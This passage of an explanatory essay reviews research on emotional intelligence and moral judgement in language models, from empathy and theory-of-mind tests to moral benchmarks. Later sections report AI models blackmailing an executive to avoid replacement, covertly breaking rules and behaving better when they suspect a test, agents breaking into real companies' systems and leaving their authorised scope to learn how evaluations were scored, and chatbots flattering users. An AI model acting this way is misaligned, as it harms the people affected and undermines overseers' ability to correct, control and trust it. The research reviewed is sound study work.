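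The classic false-belief stories are all over the web, so a model could have memorized the answers. To avoid this, Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write 40 new tasks. He paired each false-belief story with similar stories in which the person's belief was true, so a model could not succeed by always answering that the person was mistaken. GPT-4 solved about as many tasks as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

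In 2023, Tomer Ullman tested GPT-3.5, an earlier model, on a variation of a familiar story. In the original, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 could solve this version, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, it often still said the person believed there was chocolate inside. A child who understood the story would be unlikely to make this mistake, so the model had probably learned the usual pattern of such stories.

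Later models do better on stories of this kind. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as or better than the people on questions about false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but was worse at recognising a *faux pas*, when someone says something hurtful without realising it. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could often work out what the speaker knew but tended not to commit to an answer. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also succeeded on questions about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben wants Carla to believe.

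Models have had more trouble with tact. Leading models scored well below people on *TactfulToM* (2025), a set of conversations containing white lies that spare someone's feelings. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) reports weaknesses in how models represent their own mental states.

Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of these tests measure the wrong thing. A model may correctly predict what someone will do and still fail to adjust its own behaviour. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, it might predict that an opponent will play rock again but not respond with paper. The open models they tested often failed to adapt even to very simple partners. This objection matters a great deal for emotional intelligence, because knowing that a friend feels ignored doesn't help her if the conversation carries on as before.

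### Who writes the kinder reply?

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared how people rated emotional support from GPT-4 and from humans. In four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five best of ten volunteers, and the raters did not know who had written each reply. They gave GPT-4's replies an average of 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the human replies 3.50.

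The third experiment replaced the volunteers with trained responders from a crisis line in Toronto. Raters who didn't know the source preferred GPT-4's reply 74% of the time. Raters who knew the source preferred it 62% of the time, and GPT-4's lead in compassion fell from 0.83 points to 0.38.

The comparison is a limited test of the crisis-line responders' skills. They had trained to help people by telephone, where they can ask questions and hear the caller's voice, but here they had to write a single message without asking anything. In a further comparison, raters did not find their messages any more compassionate than those of the untrained volunteers. The task probably measures skill at writing a warm paragraph, which is only a small part of helping someone in a crisis.

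*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviews eight studies that measured empathy, most of which found the models' written replies at least as empathetic as doctors'. In one, clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' answers. Doctors' lack of time may explain some of this gap. They fit in replies between appointments, while the psychologist Desmond Ong says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that an AI will write him a long response at 2 a.m.

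People value the same kind of reply less when they think a machine wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described their own emotional situations and received replies. AI wrote every reply, but some were labelled as human, and participants found those more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and it shrank when participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

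In the first of these studies, the difference in empathy ratings was 0.34 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time. A student project with 272 participants and a different model, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), found a somewhat larger difference of 0.47.

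Given the choice, many people still prefer empathy from a person. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this preference. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Study*, some of Rubin's participants were willing to wait days for a human reply when a chatbot's was available immediately. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot*, one user of a chatbot for stress found its "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another thought its message was kind despite knowing it was automated.

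The preference for people could be a prejudice that will fade. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out that a parent's empathy is valuable to a child whether or not the child regards it as genuine, and that attitudes towards machines can change. But a friend's message, unlike a chatbot's, also shows the reader that somebody has given up time for her and may help again. A machine's reply can meet Kurzweil's standard of an appropriate response and still lack something that people reasonably want.

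### Whether it helps

Ratings of a reply don't show whether it helped the person who received it. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. The developers had trained Therabot further on therapy conversations written by specialists. Among its users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% and anxiety symptoms by 31%, significantly more than in the waiting-list group. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

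This is good evidence that a carefully prepared chatbot can relieve distress for some weeks, but the trial had no group who saw a therapist, so it doesn't show that Therabot works as well as one. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a user's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

The findings on loneliness are less clear. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, but they followed people for a week at most. Fang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. By the end, those who used the chatbots most were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with people. The researchers didn't control how much each person used the chatbot,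 so heavy use may have caused the loneliness, or lonely people may have used it more.

Flattery is a clearer case of a reply that pleases people and serves them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when a user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

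Suppose a man complains to an AI model that his sister didn't call after his operation. If the reply is flattering, and says that she was selfish and he deserves better, he feels understood and rates it highly. But he doesn't call his sister, who may not have known the date of the operation. A question about what she knew might annoy him, but it would be more useful. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

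The user's rating doesn't reflect the harm because he gives it immediately and has told only his side. Using such ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning can make later models worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained about its flattery. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

When the models flatter people, they can probably recognize a better response. In GECo Management, giving way to the other person is the best response in only four of the 20 situations, so a test-taker who always gave way would score 20%. The models in Schlegel's study averaged 75%. Mayer and colleagues similarly argue that people can have high emotional intelligence and fail to use it when it would help. People may fail because they are tired or angry, and chatbots may fail because training rewarded them for pleasing the user.

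### Faces, groups and years

Most of this evidence concerns written exchanges between a model and one person. At a family dinner, by contrast, someone might see that a cousin has gone quiet, guess from a glance that an uncle's joke caused it, and change the subject before anyone else notices. Systems that classify facial expressions or tones of voice have existed for years. But a label such as "sad" isn't enough to determine whether the system should speak, and the same smile can show pleasure in one person and embarrassment in another.

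Managing a group is harder still, because people's needs can conflict. A manager who comforts an employee in front of the team may humiliate him, and a manager who takes his side may anger the others. GECo Management includes conflicts at work, but the test-taker reads a complete description, picks one of five responses and doesn't face the consequences.

Emotional intelligence is hardest to test in long relationships. A good friend remembers what helped last time, knows which subjects to avoid and sometimes risks an argument to stop someone making a serious mistake. Their advice may look good only years later. A fair trial would randomly assign people to a chatbot, a human helper or both, follow them for at least a year, and ask them and their friends and relatives how they were getting on.

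## Moral judgement

Before a friend can talk someone out of a serious mistake, she has to notice that something is wrong. In the 1980s the American psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components, beginning with this one. An accountant who finds odd payments in her employer's books would need all four:

1. *Moral sensitivity* is noticing that a situation raises a moral question. She realises that the money comes out of her colleagues' pensions.
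2. *Moral judgement* is working out what one ought to do and why. She concludes that she should report it.
3. *Moral motivation* is putting that judgement ahead of other aims. She cares more about the pensions than about her promotion.
4. *Moral character* is carrying the decision through. She files the report even after her manager threatens her.

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which classifies the skills of language models, similarly separates judgement from motivation and implementation. A system could be good at the first two of Rest's components, and so give excellent advice, without acting well itself.

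### What counts as a right answer

A moral answer can agree with most people, agree with experts, rest on good reasons or be true, and it may meet some of these standards but not others. Suppose someone who enjoys beef but worries about cattle asks whether it is wrong to eat beef regularly. Most people eat meat, so they presumably think it acceptable, but many ethicists disagree. When Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy.

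A machine that answers "no" therefore agrees with most people but disagrees with most ethicists. One that answers "yes, because beef is expensive" agrees with most ethicists but gives a poor reason. Either group could also be wrong, as the many people who once accepted slavery were.

Philosophers disagree even about whether moral truths exist. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that moral truths exist, and 26% towards the view that they don't. Researchers cannot score answers directly against the truth, so tests of machines use the other three standards. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar review 69 papers on such tests and object that most assume a single right answer even where reasonable people disagree.

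### Learning from other people's verdicts

An early program called MedEthEx learned from one medical ethicist. For each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, she rated how strongly four duties applied to each option: respecting the patient's choices, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then picked the right option, and the program searched for a rule that would reproduce all her choices. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best would approximate the advice of the one who trained it.

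In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came from existing collections labelled by online workers, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Human judges accepted up to 92.1% of Delphi's verdicts, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, which had not had this training. Delphi could also handle some changes of context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong.

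Members of the public soon found serious failures. Delphi rated a white man walking towards you at night "okay" and a Black man doing the same "concerning".

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that a system trained on people's moral judgements, as Delphi was, can only mimic the people who supplied them. The training penalty shows why. If 70 of 100 workers call an act acceptable, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving "acceptable" a probability of 0.7, whether or not those 70 are right. Children also learn from other people's verdicts, but they can later question their teachers. Nothing in Delphi's training rewarded it for questioning the workers' verdicts.

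General-purpose chatbots have since made specialised systems like Delphi look unnecessary. Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that until recently many people expected machines to need either a hand-written moral theory or a special way of learning human values. They think pre-training followed by training on instructions and human feedback was enough for at least some kinds of moral reasoning. As with emotional intelligence, this is good evidence for the causal reading, because the human record is full of moral arguments that models can learn from.

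### How closely machines match public opinion

In an online game called the Moral Machine, players decide whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot save everyone. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared language models' choices with people's. Obeying the law raised a person's chance of being spared by about 40 percentage points when people chose, and by about 80 points when most GPT-4o models did. These models also favoured humans over pets more strongly than people did, but favoured the young less strongly, by 20 points instead of 50.

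If researchers report only correlations, machines can look closer to public opinion than they are. Suppose people rate three acts 3, 5 and 7 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good), and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9. The correlation is perfect, although the model's ratings are more extreme. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 60 situations that 940 people had rated. Ratings from GPT-4o and an older model correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better and bad acts as worse than people did.

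These differences would matter if someone used a model in place of a survey. They don't show that the model's judgement is worse than people's, because the average opinion may be wrong.

### Advice that people admire

Other researchers have asked people to rate machines' moral explanations. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. One passage in each pair was among the best that 68 undergraduates had written, and the other was GPT-4's first attempt.

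Before participants knew that a machine had written any of the passages, they rated GPT-4's as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students'. Ratings for compassion did not differ significantly. After the researchers revealed that a machine had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants identified it correctly more than half the time. Many said they had noticed its choice of words or the length of its answers, which averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers.

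A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference for GPT-4 to its style. The cases were also easy. Almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so the experiment mainly tested who could better explain why.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the Ethicist column in The New York Times. The 900 raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. They saw no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with some skepticism because the column's questions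 are so difficult.

The public found GPT-4o's advice as convincing as an expert's. But ordinary readers can't reliably tell good moral advice from bad on hard questions, which is one reason they need ethicists. As with the flattering chatbots, a high rating may partly reflect what readers like to hear.

### Noticing what matters

Someone who writes to an advice column has already noticed the moral problem, picked out the relevant facts and left out most of what happened, so the test does not measure the first of Rest's components.

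In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared the moral judgement of six language models with that of members of the public. In the first experiment, the models and the public answered questions about 12 published cases. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs, judging, for example, which one better identified the morally important features. Every model did at least as well as the public on every measure. The second experiment used 12 new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. On these cases, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying the morally important features.

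The researchers turned the comparisons into a score for each system. If one system scores *a* and another *b*, the estimated chance that a rater prefers the first is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*ᵇ⁻ᵃ),

with the public's score set at 0. GPT-4o's 0.33 in the first experiment means that raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's −0.35 in the second means about 41%. So the reversal was real but moderate. The researchers had also chosen the best human answer to each case, which made people look better than they typically are. Professional philosophers, who took part in the second experiment, did no better than the public.

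The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may notice more. The experiment's main lesson is that testing models on tidy summaries may not be enough. A model that reasons well about a summary may still miss the problem when a user mentions it in passing, halfway through a long message about something else.

### Marking the reasons

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how models reason about moral dilemmas, whatever conclusion they reach. For 1,000 scenarios, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, such as considering a particular person's interests or avoiding illegal advice. They weighted each criterion from −3 to +3 by importance. An AI model then checked which criteria each answer met.

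On MoReBench, models satisfied 72% to 86% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. They did much worse at explaining how conflicting considerations weigh against each other, with scores from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Scores on mathematics and programming tests did not predict scores on MoReBench. For commercial models, however, the researchers could often mark only a summary of the reasoning.

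Experts also struggled to meet the criteria. When they wrote careful answers of about 500 words to 30 of the cases, their averages were only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. A model that misses many criteria may therefore be reasoning about as well as an expert.

Zhu and Lazar think MoReBench underestimates models because it compares a model's essay with a philosopher's checklist. When they asked models to write checklists too, GPT-5.4's covered 88% of the philosophers' points and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 89%, compared with 68% and 71% for their essays. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's rule against being too specific. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 71% to 89%.

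This shows that models can identify most of the considerations philosophers think relevant, but it is weaker evidence that they can weigh them. A model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points, so listing considerations can't be very difficult. Making criteria more general also makes them easier to meet. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method doesn't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it.

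### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that tests of this kind measure *moral performance*, which is giving morally appropriate answers. *Moral competence* is giving those answers for the reasons that make them appropriate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. A model might perform well by imitating moral reasoning in its training data, which Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*.

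Researchers have proposed tests that a model would be unlikely to pass by imitation. According to UAB Reporter (2026), published by the university of one of the researchers, the tests would use cases that models have not seen before, such as an unusual one about artificial insemination within a family, which a system relying on familiar associations might condemn as incest. The researchers would also change one detail at a time. Deceiving your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, so a competent model's answer should change when the party is added, but not when the deception moves from Monday to Tuesday.

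Models have often failed such tests of consistency. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found two more systematic biases. They compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more often than people did when acting would break a moral rule but do more good overall. In a second study, with 474 people, most models also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model might say "no" when asked whether the accountant should report the payments, and "no" again when asked whether she should keep quiet. Both biases appeared again in a study with 491 people that used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The researchers also compared models before and after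 the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely cause. If so, the biases do not come from the human record.

The largest test of recent models comes from a group that includes Julia Haas. For *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas. They varied the order of the arguments, whether these came in one message or two, the user's stated opinion, and any extra information. That gave

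200 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 12,000

conversations for each of four models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Irrelevant remarks about the weather had little effect. But reversing the order of the arguments changed the verdict in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and splitting them between messages changed it in 10% to 24%. The user's opinion moved judgements towards it by up to 6.5% on average, and models adjusted their reasons as well as their verdicts.

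People are inconsistent too. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which cases were presented influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. Tennant and colleagues also chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, where a small influence can change the judgement. The models' failures count against moral competence in Haas's demanding sense, but they don't show that the models do worse than a competent adult.

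Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, does not believe current systems have moral competence. The Cosmos Institute essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* suggests these systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Both could be right, since the median human's reasoning may also fall short of May's standard.

### Can rules capture morality?

The philosopher John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that nobody can reduce a good person's moral knowledge to a set of rules. However carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will eventually give an answer that a good person would see is wrong. "Return what you borrow" is a sensible rule until a friend who lent you a knife asks for it back in a violent rage. You can add an exception for dangerous objects, but then the rule would let you keep a chef's knives when she needs them for work.

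McDowell's argument is a serious problem for systems like MedEthEx. Language models seem to avoid it, because they learn from examples and nobody writes their rules. McDowell was arguing against rules that people could write down and apply. A trained network is still a fixed calculation, and so arguably a rule of a kind, but nobody could state a rule made of a trillion numbers or use it to teach a child.

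He also thought that seeing what matters in a new case depends on sharing the concerns that give moral words their point. An outsider who had memorised every past use of "cruel" might not know how to apply it to a new case. If he is right, machines should make moral mistakes in unfamiliar cases that people would avoid. Delphi's verdicts on race and the models that missed relevant facts in Kilov's second experiment fit this prediction, but Delphi's verdicts on the bear do not. The argument gives a reason to expect such mistakes, but only tests on new cases can show how common they are.

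### Taking someone's word for it

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2009 that knowing a moral truth is different from understanding it. In one of her examples, Eleanor accepts that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. On Hills's account, someone who understands can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and use the same reasons to reach the right conclusion in a similar case.

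A machine trained only on verdicts, like Delphi, is in a similar position to Eleanor. Models trained on the wider record have also learned from the reasons given for verdicts, and they can produce new reasons. It is less clear whether they can use those reasons reliably. In 2026, the research group RIET Lab tested 12 leading models on setting out the steps from a moral principle to a verdict. The models scored low, but further experiments suggested that the required format caused much of the trouble. The results of Tennant and colleagues are more worrying, because a model that adjusts its reasons to suit the user may not have used those reasons to reach its verdict.

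Some philosophers think Hills undervalues testimony. Paulina Sliwa points out that people often do well to ask a wiser friend what to do, especially when self-interest may bias their judgement. A person might consult a machine for the same reason. But someone who simply does what the machine recommends still lacks the understanding Hills has in mind, however well the machine understands the issue.

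### Whose morality?

A model trained on everything people have written would learn arguments for and against abortion, capital punishment and eating meat. It could describe each position, but a user who asks what to do usually wants one answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes checking whether a system's judgements have a coherent structure before deciding which values it ought to have. A coherent system could still have terrible values, so this can only be a first step.

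The record also contains far more from some cultures than others. Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to an international survey of values with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. In 2024 Utkarsh Agarwal and colleagues reported that models' moral judgements also changed with the language of the question.

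The tests have a similar bias. More than half of MoReBench's experts lived in the United States and another 17% in Britain. In a companion test, models reason within five moral theories, all from Western philosophy. Even among these, models did better with Immanuel Kant's theory of duty (66%) and Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism (65%) than with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58%).

A competent adult also grows up in a particular culture, so a machine with American values could still match human moral judgement. Unlike a person, though, one machine may advise people in a hundred countries. Developers can reduce its cultural bias by collecting more material from other cultures, and Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to write separate tests for each culture.

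Such tests would show whether a model knows what people in Lagos or Lahore expect of a good son, but not whether it could recognise that a whole society was wrong. Researchers might test this with a moral version of Hassabis's test, training a model only on texts from before the movement to abolish slavery and seeing whether it came to condemn slavery. A few early writers had already condemned it, so researchers would also need to check that the model was not just repeating them.

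## From moral judgement to moral conduct

An accountant may conclude that she should report a theft from her colleagues' pensions and still keep quiet. She would need Rest's last two components, moral motivation and moral character, to act on her judgement.

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought good conduct would follow from good judgement, because "he who knows the good chooses the good". He measured moral reasoning by asking people about dilemmas and scoring the reasons they gave. One dilemma was whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that his dying wife needs.

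In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), Augusto Blasi compared this view with evidence from studies of delinquency, honesty and altruism. On the whole, the studies seemed to support a link between moral reasoning and action, though he qualified this for each kind of behaviour. However, in *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education* (2019), Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues cite his paper for the finding that moral reasoning accounts for only 10% of the variation in moral behaviour.

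That link is weak but not trivial. Suppose that, of 200 teenagers, half reason well and half badly, and half of the 200 have broken the law. If reasoning accounts for 10% of the variation in lawbreaking, the correlation is √0.10 ≈ 0.32, so about 34 of the 100 good reasoners and 66 of the 100 poor reasoners would have broken the law.

*Moral reasoning in adolescent offenders* (Férriz Romeral, Sobral Fernández and Gómez Fraguela, 2018) found a similar correlation, 0.34, between weaker moral reasoning and recorded crime in 72 studies of 9,819 young people. The true figure may be lower, because studies that found no link probably went unpublished. The paper also cites two reviews of a wider range of behaviour, and each found a correlation of 0.20, which accounts for 4% of the variation.

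Blasi's own explanation was that people act on a moral judgement when they feel responsible for acting and when being moral is central to how they see themselves. An accountant who thinks of herself as honest would find it harder to live with keeping quiet.

### Knowing without caring

Psychopaths seem to show the widest gap between moral judgement and moral conduct. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. All three groups showed the same pattern of judgements. For example, they all found harming someone by physical contact less acceptable than doing so at a distance.

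Other researchers have found small differences in moral judgement linked to psychopathy. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. Psychopathy correlated 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas and 0.10 with weaker moral reasoning, so it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either.

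But written dilemmas may miss what psychopaths lack. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathy did affect judgements about causing distress, and argues that the usual dilemmas mainly test abstract principles. The law in many places also distinguishes knowing that society prohibits an act from appreciating that it is wrong. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* warns that psychopaths' statements about right and wrong may be merely verbal.

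A high score on written dilemmas shows that a language model can say what is wrong, as Cima's psychopathic offenders could, but not that it will act on that judgement.

### Whether knowledge can motivate

The 18th-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that an umbrella keeps off the rain gives you a reason to take one only if you want to stay dry. Applied to morality, the argument runs:

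1. Moral knowledge consists of beliefs about right and wrong.
2. A belief leads to action only when combined with a desire or feeling.
3. So someone could have complete moral knowledge and no motivation to act on it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar claim about machines. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) uses the thesis to argue that greater intelligence would not by itself make an algorithm moral. But the thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which goals a machine is likely to get from a particular kind of training.

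Kohlberg's view is a form of *motivational internalism*, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is thereby moved, at least a little, not to do it. Internalists can explain the psychopath by saying that he makes no sincere moral judgements and only reports what other people call wrong, much as an atheist can tell you what a religion counts as a sin.

If Hume is right, a machine that had read all of ethics could understand every argument and be indifferent to all of them. Its conduct would depend on the goals its training had given it. If the internalists are right, a machine that made sincere moral judgements would have some motivation to act well, though a stronger aim could outweigh it. But reading may not be enough for sincere judgement. If the machine behaved badly, internalists could say that it had only learned what people call wrong. On either view, a developer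 cannot infer that a machine will behave well because it answers moral questions well.

The causal reading is more likely to be right if machines can learn good conduct by imitation. The human record shows people keeping promises as well as arguing about them, so a model might learn good habits along with the arguments. But the record also shows people breaking promises, and pre-training rewards a model equally for predicting a swindler's letter and an honest one.

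### Training for conduct

Developers therefore train models directly on how to behave. In the most common method, a second network learns to predict which of two answers human raters would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Tests can then show that the model usually behaves as the raters wanted in situations like those the raters saw, but not how it behaves where raters would mistake bad conduct for good, as they did when they preferred flattering advice.

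Written principles make the aim more explicit. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is much longer. It gives reasons for most of its instructions and relies heavily on the model's judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. For now, Anthropic also wants the model to put not undermining human oversight above its other values, because training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing. Like Blasi, Anthropic relies partly on identity, and hopes the model will treat these values as its own. Publishing the constitution lets outsiders see when a model departs from it, but is not evidence that the model complies.

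OpenAI has also trained models to recall its written rules and reason about them before answering. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested a version of this training intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests, it reduced the rate of such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments suggested that this awareness improved their behaviour. Some of the gain might therefore disappear when a model sees no sign of a test.

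Training for success can work against all three methods. Imagine an agent that finishes a task in 60% of attempts if it keeps to the rules and 90% if it breaks them. Each finished task earns one point. If the developers catch a fifth of the violations and deduct a point for each, breaking the rules earns an average of

0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points,

compared with 0.6 for keeping them. Reinforcement learning would then make violations more common, however well the model could explain why the rules were right.

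### Stated values and chosen actions

Several researchers have compared models' stated values with the actions they choose. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen et al., 2025) does this for a range of cultures and social situations. The highest rate of agreement was 0.653, for GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-3.5 mostly scored below 0.25, though both models are now old.

*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) objects that Shen and colleagues did not measure the same gap in people. In its experiment, people and models judged how likely each of several targets was to be secured, then chose one to attack. In 24.7% of cases, people attacked the target they thought most likely to be secured, while an ordinary model did so almost every time. After further training on a quarter of the data from each group of human players, models did so about as often as people. The game had no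 moral content, but the results show that people are inconsistent too, and that a little training can greatly change how well a model's actions fit its stated beliefs.

Reasoning before acting may help less than one would hope. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes failures of reasoning to align values with actions in open-ended dialogue, and notes that earlier tests relied on multiple-choice questions and prompts that mentioned values. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports three cases in which a model on a simple grid correctly stated that a wall blocked its way and then chose to move in that direction.

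Models can also act against a moral judgement they have just made. In a 2025 experiment published by Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues had models manage the email of an invented company. Each model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and some models noted that blackmail was unethical before going ahead. Telling the models not to do this reduced blackmail but didn't eliminate it. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

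### Why agents overstepped in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

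A locksmith hired to test an office's security might break into the building next door because his client wrote down the wrong address, because he thinks that building is part of the exercise, or because he is so keen to succeed that he ignores the limits of the job. In each case, he would know that burglary is wrong.

Lack of moral knowledge is similarly the least likely cause of the incidents. Models that can list most of the points philosophers raise about a dilemma can certainly classify breaking into a company's computers as wrong. They may still have lacked other information, such as the fact that the company was real. Faulty instructions probably contributed to the Anthropic cases, because people had set up the tests incorrectly. Such faults explain less about GPT-6.1 Astra, because it left its authorised scope, which somebody must have set.

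Motivation, meaning what training has led an agent to pursue, is the explanation that best fits the Hugging Face attack. METR investigated and concluded that the attack's main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored. An agent trained to get high scores might well pursue that aim. Developers could check this explanation by repeating such a test safely in a simulation and changing one thing at a time. If agents still attacked a target after clearly acknowledging that it was off limits, ignorance and poor instructions would be much weaker explanations.

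### Agents without feelings

Véliz argues that even a machine that always behaved well would not be a moral agent. In her view, acting morally means acting for moral reasons, such as the fact that an act would hurt someone. She thinks only a being that has felt some pleasure and pain can care about such reasons, and she sees no good evidence that algorithms feel anything. She says a robot that carries someone's shopping is following an instruction, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like.

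She also expects machines without feelings to pursue stand-ins for morality and go wrong in new situations. In her example, a robot programmed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Current language models handle that example correctly, but chatbots that flatter users and agents that chase scores do pursue stand-ins for what their developers wanted.

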